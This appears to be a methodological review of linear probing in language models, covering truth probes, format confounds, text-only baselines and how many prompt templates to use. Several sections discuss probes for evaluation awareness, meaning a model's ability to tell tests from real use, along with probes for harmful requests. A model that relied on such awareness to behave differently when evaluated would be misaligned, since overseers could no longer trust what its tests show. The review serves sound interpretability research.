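### Grids from studies of truth

Most published grids are for probes that separate true statements from false ones, and they compare datasets instead of templates. Changing the dataset changes the questions as well as the wording, so transfer is a harder test in these grids than in the invented example.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They then tested the probes on HaluEval, where each item has a question, a passage and an answer. The AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, depending on the model, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. An AUC of 0.18 means that the original probe usually scored wrong answers above correct ones, and reversing its output would give 0.82. A result that far below chance therefore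 suggests that the activations still hold relevant information.

Cho and colleagues describe the problem as one of orientation because the weights of the two probes were almost at right angles. But the 0.99 could come from something specific to HaluEval, such as a difference in phrasing between its correct and incorrect answers. In that case, the two probes would have learned different properties, and no single direction of correctness would have moved.

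Their results from training on several datasets are better evidence of a signal shared across datasets. They trained a probe on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. Compared with training on TruthfulQA alone, this raised the average AUC over three test datasets from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B and from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B. The AUC for the smallest GPT-2 model stayed at 0.50. All the models that improved substantially were both larger than the GPT-2 models and trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain the improvement.

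*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar grid for Llama-3.3-70B. Every cell on the diagonal was above 0.95. Probes transferred well among five types of true and false statements, but none of them detected sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on cases where a lie was the expected answer scored about 0.28 on the five main types. Training on all the datasets at once gave high scores on every one, so some directions worked for all of them, even though most of the separately trained probes had not learned such a direction.

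The wording of the statements can also produce high or low transfer scores. Garg measured this by training a predictor on letter combinations from one dataset and testing it, unchanged, on another. The result is a floor for the corresponding cell of the grid. Garg compared these floors with the accuracy of truth probes that Marks and Tegmark had published for Llama-2:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | 13B probe | 70B probe |
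|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Wording can't explain the success with translations. For "smaller than", the 13B probe has an accuracy of 0.07, and the predictor that sees only the wording has an accuracy of 0. Presumably both learned which pairs of numbers make "larger than" true, and the same pairs make "smaller than" false. Without the floor for comparison, the probe's 0.07 could look like evidence that the model had reversed its representation of truth.

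### Why random tokens might lower the score

In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, using a new set of ten random tokens for each name lowered the scores, but using the same question for every place made little difference.

To see why the fresh draws could matter, consider a single extra token at the start of a prompt. In a layer of attention, each token takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and earlier tokens, with weights that add up to 1. The new token takes a share α of the total. The other weights shrink but keep their proportions. *Model Whisper* (2025) derives the result for the first layer:

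new output = (1 − α) × old output + α × b

where b is a vector that depends only on the added token. Suppose α is 0.2 for every name. The old output shrinks to 80% of its size and every name receives the same shift, 0.2b. A retrained probe can undo both changes by making its weights 25% larger and adjusting its constant. In reality α varies from name to name, which adds some noise, but all of it lies along b. A probe with thousands of weights can usually avoid one direction.

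If each name gets its own random tokens, b differs from name to name. The noise then points in many directions, and some of it is likely to overlap with the direction of latitude. Random tokens can include pieces of place names, which might be especially disruptive. The probe can't subtract a different shift for each place, because its only input is the final activation.

The formula is exact only for the first layer. The extra tokens change the activations that later layers receive, so a fixed prefix can do more there than shift and shrink them. The argument gives a reason to expect a fixed prefix to do less harm, but an experiment would have to test whether it does.

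The amount of extra noise needed is small. If v is the variance of the noise divided by that of the signal, then

R² = 1/(1 + v)

Raising v from 0.111 to 0.25 lowers R² from 0.90 to 0.80. But v also rises if the signal weakens. Nonsense before a name might make the model less likely to recognise a stadium, in which case some of the information really would be missing.

The simplest test is to draw ten random tokens once and put the same ten before every name. If the score returns to about 0.90, the variation between prefixes caused the drop. If it stays at 0.80, a random prefix lowers the score even when it is constant. A score of 0.88 would mean that a fifth of the drop remains without the variation.

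A second test is to run each name with five different random prefixes, average the five activations, and train and test the probe on the averages. In the example, the prefixes raised v by 0.139, and averaging would cut that increase to about 0.028 and raise R² from 0.80 to 0.88. If the prefixes instead weakened recall by a similar amount whatever their tokens, averaging would help much less.

The closest published experiment is by Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*. They put five fixed lists of random words before texts and retrained probes for toxicity, sentiment, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another. On toxicity and sentiment, BERT generally did better with any prompt, including the random ones, while GPT-2 did worse. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, as Llama-2 does, so its result is relevant to the idea that fixed prefixes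 are harmless. However, sensible prompts lowered its scores too, so the drop wasn't due to the random words being nonsense.

The study can't settle the question for names. Its models are small and old, and its main results use an average over all the tokens in the prompt. Much of that average can come from the added words, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark read only the last token of the name.

### When a conversation reverses the answer

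The prompts so far have been a few words long. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied much longer ones. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer. They then trained a probe to recognise the factual answer from the activation at "Yes" or "No". The training questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

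Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. The probe, trained without this prompt, scored false answers above true ones. It may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to find a direction that worked for both.

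The researchers then replayed a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe still worked on general questions, but it reversed on questions about chakras. The same thing happened with a conversation about whether the model was conscious. When the model played both sides of a debate about this, the scores switched back and forth with the role. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The conversations also had much less effect on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

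A constant shift can't explain the reversal. The researchers measured the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false answer, and adding the same amount to both leaves that difference unchanged. The direction still worked on the general questions, whose scores held up after the same conversation. The change was specific to certain questions, so a single average over all of them could have hidden it.

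The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. The probe may still be tracking the answer that fits the model's current role, even after training on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation over a change in what the model believes.

They did not train a probe within the conversations. Training one on half of the chakra questions and testing it on the other half would show whether true and false answers remained separable, with the sign reversed. The chakra questions suit this test better than the consciousness questions, because the correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is open to dispute.

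### Do typos reveal brittle knowledge?

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked whether models represent the truth of a statement robustly or only when its wording resembles their training data. They retrained their probes because a transferred probe can fail even when the model still represents the information. They take a retrained probe's poor performance on altered statements as evidence that the knowledge itself is fragile.

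They altered statements in five ways:

- typos, with one to five characters added, removed or replaced
- stray punctuation, every 25 characters at the mildest setting and every 5 at the most severe
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true
- clauses in the order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

The statements came from four datasets. The simplest, True-False, contains claims about subjects such as cities and animals. The researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo-2 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each altered version, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the activation at the statement's final token. They also used a method called P(True), in which they showed the model six examples, asked it whether the statement was correct, and compared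 the probabilities of the two answers.

To measure how unusual the altered text was, they calculated its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data is public, text with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in that data (correlation −0.69).

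With Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. For the smallest Llama model, Haller and colleagues report a starting AUC of only 0.59. As perplexity rose, AUC fell, and it did so on all four datasets for the 8B model. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, with more negative numbers meaning a faster loss. Here are some of the slopes for True-False:

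| Model | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The slopes are hard to compare between models because they depend on how much perplexity rises as well as how much AUC falls. A model whose perplexity rises less with typos could have a steeper slope for the same drop in AUC. A flat slope could mean that a probe was robust or that it never worked. The linear probe on Gemma-3 4B, for example, has a slope of 0.00 on every dataset. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for a similar reason.

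The main difficulty is that altered text may be harder to process. If a typo turns "Fenway" into "Fewnay", the model may fail to recognise the stadium even though its knowledge of Fenway Park is intact. Typos and stray punctuation also split words into unfamiliar tokens. Busigin and Pinter found that this can change a model's predictions completely. Some typos may also change the facts in the text, for example by altering a digit in a date.

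The 70B model provides the best evidence for this alternative. Its neural-network probe declined much faster than the 8B model's, but its P(True) declined more slowly. Both measures use the same model and statements, so differences in perplexity can't explain the gap between them. The 70B model could still classify many of the altered statements when prompted, even though a probe at the end of the statement had trouble separating them. P(True) adds a question, six examples and several more tokens of processing, any of which might help.

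The choice of layer may have widened this gap, because Haller and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the original statements and used it for the altered ones too. Yoda's word order can also change which word comes last, and therefore which token the probe reads.

The effect of translation is harder to explain as a processing problem. Translation lowered the AUC of the 8B model's probe without measurably raising perplexity, so the French and Spanish sentences don't seem to have been unusual for the model. This fits the idea that some knowledge is tied to English wording. But perplexity is an average per token, and tokenizers often split text in other languages into smaller pieces, many of which are easy to predict, so equal perplexity in two languages doesn't guarantee that the text is equally easy to understand. The translation program may also have introduced mistakes.

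Negation had almost no effect on the retrained probes. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes fail on negated statements when transferred without retraining. Together, these findings match the result for the question in the invented grid, where the information was still available to a new probe.

Haller and colleagues also examined only the questions that the 8B model had answered correctly from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Probe scores on these fell about as fast as on the full set, so the decline can't have come only from facts the model never had. This result doesn't show that the facts themselves are fragile, because the model had answered the questions in their original wording.

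A direct test would be to have the model correct each altered statement before judging it. If it restores "Fewnay Park is in Boston" to the original and then recognises it as true, it still has the knowledge despite the typo. A second probe, trained to identify the subject of the statement from the same activations, would help show where the failure occurs. If both probes get worse, the model is probably having trouble reading the text. If the subject remains easy to decode but truth does not, Haller and colleagues' interpretation becomes much more convincing.

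## Separating the property from the format of the prompt

Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements in the same ways, so a probe couldn't separate them by their typos. Many other studies take their positive and negative examples from different sources, with different wording, so a probe can learn the wording instead of the property.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether a model's activations reveal how famous a person is. The famous people come from a quiz, in questions such as "Where was Marie Curie born?", and the obscure people come from a local archive, in unfinished statements such as "Edith Marlow was born in". The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, which is a question mark for every famous person and "in" for every obscure one. A probe that only detects question marks will classify everyone correctly, including people who weren't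 in its training set, because the test set also puts famous people in questions and obscure people in statements.

A small calculation shows why a probe would prefer the format. Let one number in the activation record fame, as +1 or −1 plus noise with a variance of 1. Let another record the format, as +1 for a question or −1 for a statement, with a noise variance of only 0.1. If the noise is normal and independent, the best linear probe weights each number by the gap between its averages for the two groups, divided by its noise variance. The gaps are equal in this training set, so the format gets ten times the weight of fame:

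score = fame number + 10 × format number

The score's noise has a standard deviation of √(1 + 100 × 0.1) ≈ 3.3. Famous people have an average score of 11 in questions, where the probe is right 99.95% of the time, but 1 − 10 = −9 in statements, where it is right 0.3% of the time.

If the researcher instead puts both famous and obscure people in both formats, the format number has the same average for each group, so it gets no weight. The new probe uses only the fame number and is right 84% of the time in either format. That is lower than the original experiment's 99.95%, but the new probe detects fame much better.

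Reading the last token of the name wouldn't solve the problem here, because "Where was" comes before the name. It would work if the question were "Marie Curie was born where?", since both formats would then start with the name.

### Why subtracting the format is not enough

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a confound of this kind in Qwen3-14B. They took 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive reasoning and one for abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a single benchmark, so the probe could equally have been identifying the benchmark.

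The researchers then used regression to remove any variation in the activations that was predictable from the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that the probe had relied entirely on format.

That conclusion is too strong. Removing the part of the activations that the source benchmark predicts makes the average activation the same for all three benchmarks, and therefore for all three types of reasoning. A linear probe would then drop to chance even if the model represented the type of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove real information along with the format. Separating the type of reasoning from the format requires data that presents each type in several formats.

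### Tests and ordinary requests in two formats

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a dataset for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. Benchmark questions have a recognisable layout, often with four lettered options, so those probes could have learned to detect that layout.

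The design crosses the purpose of a prompt with its format:

| Format | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | opening messages from ShareGPT |

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard benchmarks of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic, respectively. ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogue. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the ShareGPT requests, leaving out those that didn't suit any benchmark format.

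Devbunova trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark tests and casual requests, as in the earlier studies. The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova selected messages to match the length distribution, with 1,076 prompts in each group. A second probe was trained on all four cells. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

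| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and wrong on almost all others. Its accuracy averages 51% over the four cells, about the same as guessing, compared with 98% for the probe trained on all four. Other layers gave similar results.

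Devbunova also rewrote casual requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout. The standard probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation", so it was detecting layout rather than formal language.

The rewriting initially hid part of the format effect, because DeepSeek-V3 had added answers to some of the requests, for example in a field marked "Answer:". With those answers present, the standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to 94–95%.

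### What the recovery means

The second probe's success shows that, for these four groups of prompts, the activations contain information that separates tests from ordinary requests across formats, even though the standard probe failed to use it. The model, the layer and the type of probe were the same, and only the training data changed. Layout alone was enough to separate the groups in the original data, so the standard probe could fit that data without using this information.

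It's less clear what the second probe learned. All the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT, and none of the tests did. The probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT prompts, perhaps from the topics people ask chatbots about. The casual tests were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only for the two groups used to train the standard probe.

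The casual tests are a weak stand-in for real ones. They use the opening line of a MuTual dialogue without the question that would make it a test. That line may contain nothing that suggests an evaluation, so the standard probe's 0% may be reasonable. Devbunova describes this group as an approximation. The rewritten requests have the opposite problem, because a multiple-choice question looks like a test whatever its source.

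Another result suggests that the second probe didn't learn to recognise tests in general. Devbunova applied both probes to AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests used to test a model's safety. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use.

The experiment covers one model and only linear probes, and Devbunova does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness. The evidence against the standard probe is stronger than the evidence for its replacement. A researcher could strengthen the case for the replacement by testing it on casual tests and ordinary requests from sources outside its training data.

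*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses matched pairs of prompts that set the same task, one framed as a test and the other as ordinary use. A probe then can't rely on the task or its source to tell them apart. It can still learn the particular words of the framing, so the researcher would need to test it on new framings.

### Predicting the label from the text alone

A crossed dataset removes only the confounds its designer thought of. A text-only baseline, like the spelling floors that Garg calculated for place names, can find others. Garg also used words and letter combinations to calculate floors for two well-known claims: that language models represent the truth of a statement and that they build a picture of the user.

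The claim about users comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Language models wrote the conversations, playing users with known attributes. One set of probes used the activations after a prompt to the model about the user, and another used those at the end of the user's message. All scores in the table are accuracies.

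| Attribute | Text-only floor (95% interval) | Probe, after asking about the user | Probe, at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A text classifier that counts words and letters works about as well as a probe that reads the model's activations. The text classifier was about as accurate when Garg gave it only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. Some clues came from the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on the three attributes with enough data.

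These floors don't show that Llama-2 fails to represent its users' attributes, because the conversations were written to reveal those attributes and so left a probe almost no room to outperform a word counter. A more useful test would use clues that take some knowledge to interpret. For example, someone who mentions seeing a band on its 1974 tour is probably not a teenager, but a word counter can't detect that unless its training data contains similar clues.

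The wording of the prompts is less of a problem for the claim about truth. Garg's text classifier was close to chance within most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets of true and false statements. Its accuracy on statements about cities, for example, was 0.46. The exceptions were the statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, where its accuracy was 0.97–0.99. A probe trained and tested on those statements therefore provides little evidence about the model.

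Testing a probe on a different dataset from the one it was trained on is more informative, because the wording changes. The earlier comparison of truth probes showed that wording can't explain the transfer from numbers to translations. Garg found that it also can't explain the transfer from statements about cities and their negations to negated translations. The floor was 0.50, and the published probes scored 0.96 for Llama-2-13B and 0.99 for Llama-2-70B.

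Including the negations matters for the same reason as crossing formats in Devbunova's experiment. The city and country belong together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe trained only on positive statements can learn either truth or whether the city and country belong together. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on positive statements and tested them on the negations, the 13B probe had an accuracy of 0.75, while the 70B probe scored 0.37, below chance and close to Garg's floor of 0.35. The floor fell below 0.5 because the classifier had memorised some of the pairs, and adding "not" reversed their labels.

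Other datasets of true and false answers have more clues in their wording. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) uses six simple features related to negation, hedging and length to predict which answers in TruthfulQA are correct, with an AUC of 0.715. The number of negations was the most useful feature. Cho and colleagues trained their original truth probes on TruthfulQA, so those probes could have learned some of the same patterns.

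Sometimes a classifier that sees only the names does about as well as the language model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models text that contradicted a known fact, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. They used the activations to measure which answer was stronger, sorted the results into three groups, and had the models predict the group from a few examples. They took success as evidence of introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a classifier only on the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Its accuracy was 0.50–0.57, compared with 0.42–0.54 for the models. The models might still have been introspecting, but the task didn't require it.

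### Test sets in which the words mislead

A text-only baseline is most useful when the obvious words don't reveal the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests in XSTest, where alarming words appear in both safe and harmful prompts. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. On types of prompt left out of training, the best text classifier had an AUC of 0.73, while probes on four models scored 0.88–0.93.

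The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, another set of harmful and harmless requests, where the probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the classifier 0.64. OR-Bench's harmless requests were chosen because they sounded harmful, and the probes classified 29–42% of them as unsafe, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes were therefore responding partly to how dangerous a request sounded. Testing on XSTest alone would have made them look much better at recognising harm itself.

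Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested probes on requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes predicted whether a request needed outside information, whether it needed any processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. In one misleading request, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the answer.

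On ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three properties right 92–95% of the time, compared with 86% for the best text-only baseline. On the misleading requests, the probes scored 58–62% and the best baseline 39%, so the gap grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24. This larger gap is better evidence that the probes had learned more than word associations, although the misleading words clearly still affected them.

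### Does the model know that it doesn't know?

When a model lacks a fact, it may refuse to answer or confabulate, meaning it confidently gives a wrong answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked whether a probe could predict which of these the model would do before it wrote anything, and identified two confounds in earlier work.

If the easy questions are about events before the model's training cutoff and the hard ones are about later events, a probe meant to detect correct answers may only detect recent years. Kazei therefore included obscure questions about events before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Of the 784 questions in the full set, 296 are about events before the cutoff (143 well-known and 153 obscure) and 488 are about later events.

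The other confound is the question's wording, which may reveal how hard the question is. Kazei trained four baselines without access to the activations. One used the words and pairs of words in the question. Another used simple features such as the question's length, the year it mentioned and the number of capitalised words. A third added the subject area, and a fourth also added the category, such as "obscure". Kazei compared each probe with the best of these baselines. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B.

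| What the probe predicts | Best baseline | Probe | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 0.800 | 0.824 | +2.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 0.818 | 0.848 | +3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions | 0.830 | 0.805 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 0.820 | 0.894 | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 0.774 | 0.870 | +9.6 |

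On questions from before the cutoff, the probe's accuracy is 0.848, compared with 0.527 from always giving the more common label. The question's wording and category account for nearly all of that improvement. Small differences in the probe's favor are also likely by chance, because Kazei used the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines.

The results for refusals are stronger. Qwen refused only questions about events after its cutoff, so the last row of the table is the fairest comparison. But the probe seems to detect that the model is about to begin a refusal, and may not detect the model's awareness that it doesn't know the answer. Nearly all the refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into tokens, the top ten were all forms of "as". The probe also worked best at the last layer, just before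 the model wrote its first token.

How well probes predict correct answers also depends on the model. On two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. If Kazei had studied only Qwen on the original questions, the results would have suggested that small models contain little information about whether their answers will be correct.

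Kazei notes that a better text classifier might raise the baselines. A small language model is one option, because it can pick up meaning that word counts miss. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted one of that model's response patterns with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had never produced those responses, reached 0.72, apparently by detecting ambiguous prompts. The gap between the two could still come partly from the larger model understanding the prompts better.

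### How to separate property and format

The experiment on fame can serve as an example.

1. List everything that differs between the groups apart from fame. Besides the template, this could include the source, the length, the punctuation and the token that the probe reads.

2. Put every person in every format. Marie Curie and Edith Marlow should each appear in a question and in a statement. Using the same people in both avoids the problem in Devbunova's data, where each cell had its own source or had gone through a rewriting model. If a language model has to rewrite some prompts, have it rewrite the others too, so that its style doesn't mark one group.

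3. Keep all prompts about the same person on one side of the train-test split.

4. Train one probe on famous people in questions and obscure people in statements, and another on all four combinations. Report the accuracy for each combination, since an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. If only the second probe works throughout, the first was relying on the format.

5. Test the second probe on a format that it wasn't trained on, such as an entry in a list of names. Success on questions and statements alone could come from learning what fame looks like in each of those two formats.

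6. Train a text-only baseline on the same prompts and the same split. Include words, short letter combinations, length and punctuation, and choose between classifiers on part of the training data. For fame, the names themselves may contain clues that crossing the formats can't remove, so train another baseline on the names alone.

7. Calculate the difference between the probe and the best baseline on the same test items, with an interval. If the baseline is already at 0.98, a better probe can add almost nothing, and the researcher should look for people whose names and descriptions don't give away how famous they are.

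## Choosing how many prompts to test and what to report

The fame experiment uses two formats, but a researcher could write hundreds of others. Templates are a sample of possible wordings, just as the test places are a sample of places.

Psychologists have the same problem with the pictures and words they show to participants. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, point out that most analyses ignore the sampling of these materials, which can seriously bias the results. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show that with a fixed set of materials, the chance of detecting a real effect typically levels off as researchers add participants, possibly at a low value. Adding places to a probing study with one template has a similar limit.

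### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much the template matters for probes of evaluation awareness, the property that Devbunova studied. Noël wrote six framings that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and put the same task text in all twelve. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary one gives 36 pairs.

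For each pair, Noël averaged a model's activations under the two framings and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction serves as the probe without further training. Noël used it to separate 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of which represent tests and half ordinary requests.

A model's score was the largest distance between its AUC and 0.5 at any layer, whether the AUC was above or below 0.5. If the AUCs at three layers were 0.55, 0.31 and 0.62, the score would be 0.19, because 0.31 is the furthest from 0.5.

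Researchers have used such scores to ask whether larger models are better at recognising tests. The table gives Noël's scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. Every row uses the same test framing, in which an oversight team monitors the session, and only the ordinary framing changes. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
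|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. With only four models, a correlation can be extreme even when there is no steady trend. In the last row, the three larger models have almost the same score, so the negative correlation comes from the smallest model alone.

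To check whether the trends were noise from the choice of prompts, Noël fitted them separately on two halves of the 400 prompts. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after adjusting for the smaller size of each half. The trends are therefore mostly reproducible for these four models, though a fifth model might not follow them. Two other families gave similarly wide ranges, from −0.622 to +0.999 for six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four sizes of OLMo-2.

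*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with model size across 15 models. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no consistent rise across 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as the models got larger.

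Noël attributes the disagreement to framing because both results lie within the range of the 36 pairs. Noël's experiment shows that framing can reverse the trend, but not that it caused this disagreement. Both studies appear to have built their probes from the same 203 contrasting prompts, so a difference in those prompts is unlikely to be the explanation. The studies also tested mostly different models.

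### How far the directions moved

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. When Noël built two directions from the same pair of framings, using different tasks for each, their cosine was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

The first figure is high partly because the same task text appears under both framings, so most of the text's effect cancels in the subtraction and the effect of the framing remains. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.9925 to the direction from the full set. With Manek's released prompts, whose wording varies from item to item, a single item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

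Other researchers have found that directions depend on the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Cosine similarities between vectors from the same data but different types of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct made some truth directions almost perpendicular to the originals. A retrained probe may still find the information after such a change.

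### Splitting the variance

Suppose model A scores 0.80 under one template and 0.70 under another, while model B scores 0.75 and 0.65. The second template lowers both scores by 0.10, and A leads by 0.05 under both. If B instead scored 0.70 and 0.80, A would lead under the first template and B under the second, and the two models would have the same average. The template would have no overall effect, but it would interact with the model.

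The same change in wording can affect different models very differently. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested models on simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instructions lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46.

Variance components divide the total variance in the scores among these sources. To estimate them, a researcher scores every model under every template, on several separate blocks of test items. The variance of the models' averages overestimates the real differences between models, because even equally good models would have slightly different averages over a handful of templates. Statistical software estimates how much of this variance comes from interactions and noise and subtracts it.

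In Noël's main experiment, with the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items.

### Why more templates help more than more items

Once a researcher has the components, the expected reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

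where k is the number of templates, n is the number of item blocks, and kn is their product. The component σ²m is the variance between models, σ²mw is the interaction between model and template, σ²mi is the interaction between model and items, and σ²res is everything else. A reliability of 1 means that the models' average scores differ only because the models do.

The formula comes from generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing use to decide how many examiners and questions they need. It leaves out a template's overall effect, because a template that lowers every model's score equally doesn't change the models' ranking. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that a claim about the level of a score, such as an R² above 0.9, needs a second version of the formula that includes this effect.

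As an invented example, let the four components be 1, 2, 0.2 and 0.4, in the order of the formula. One template and four item blocks give

1 / (1 + 2/1 + 0.2/4 + 0.4/4) = 1/3.15 ≈ 0.32

The next table shows what happens when the researcher adds templates or items.

| Templates | Item blocks | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.81 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.33 |

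A common target is 0.80, which takes eleven templates here. With only one template, no number of items would be enough, because adding items doesn't reduce the 2 in the denominator.

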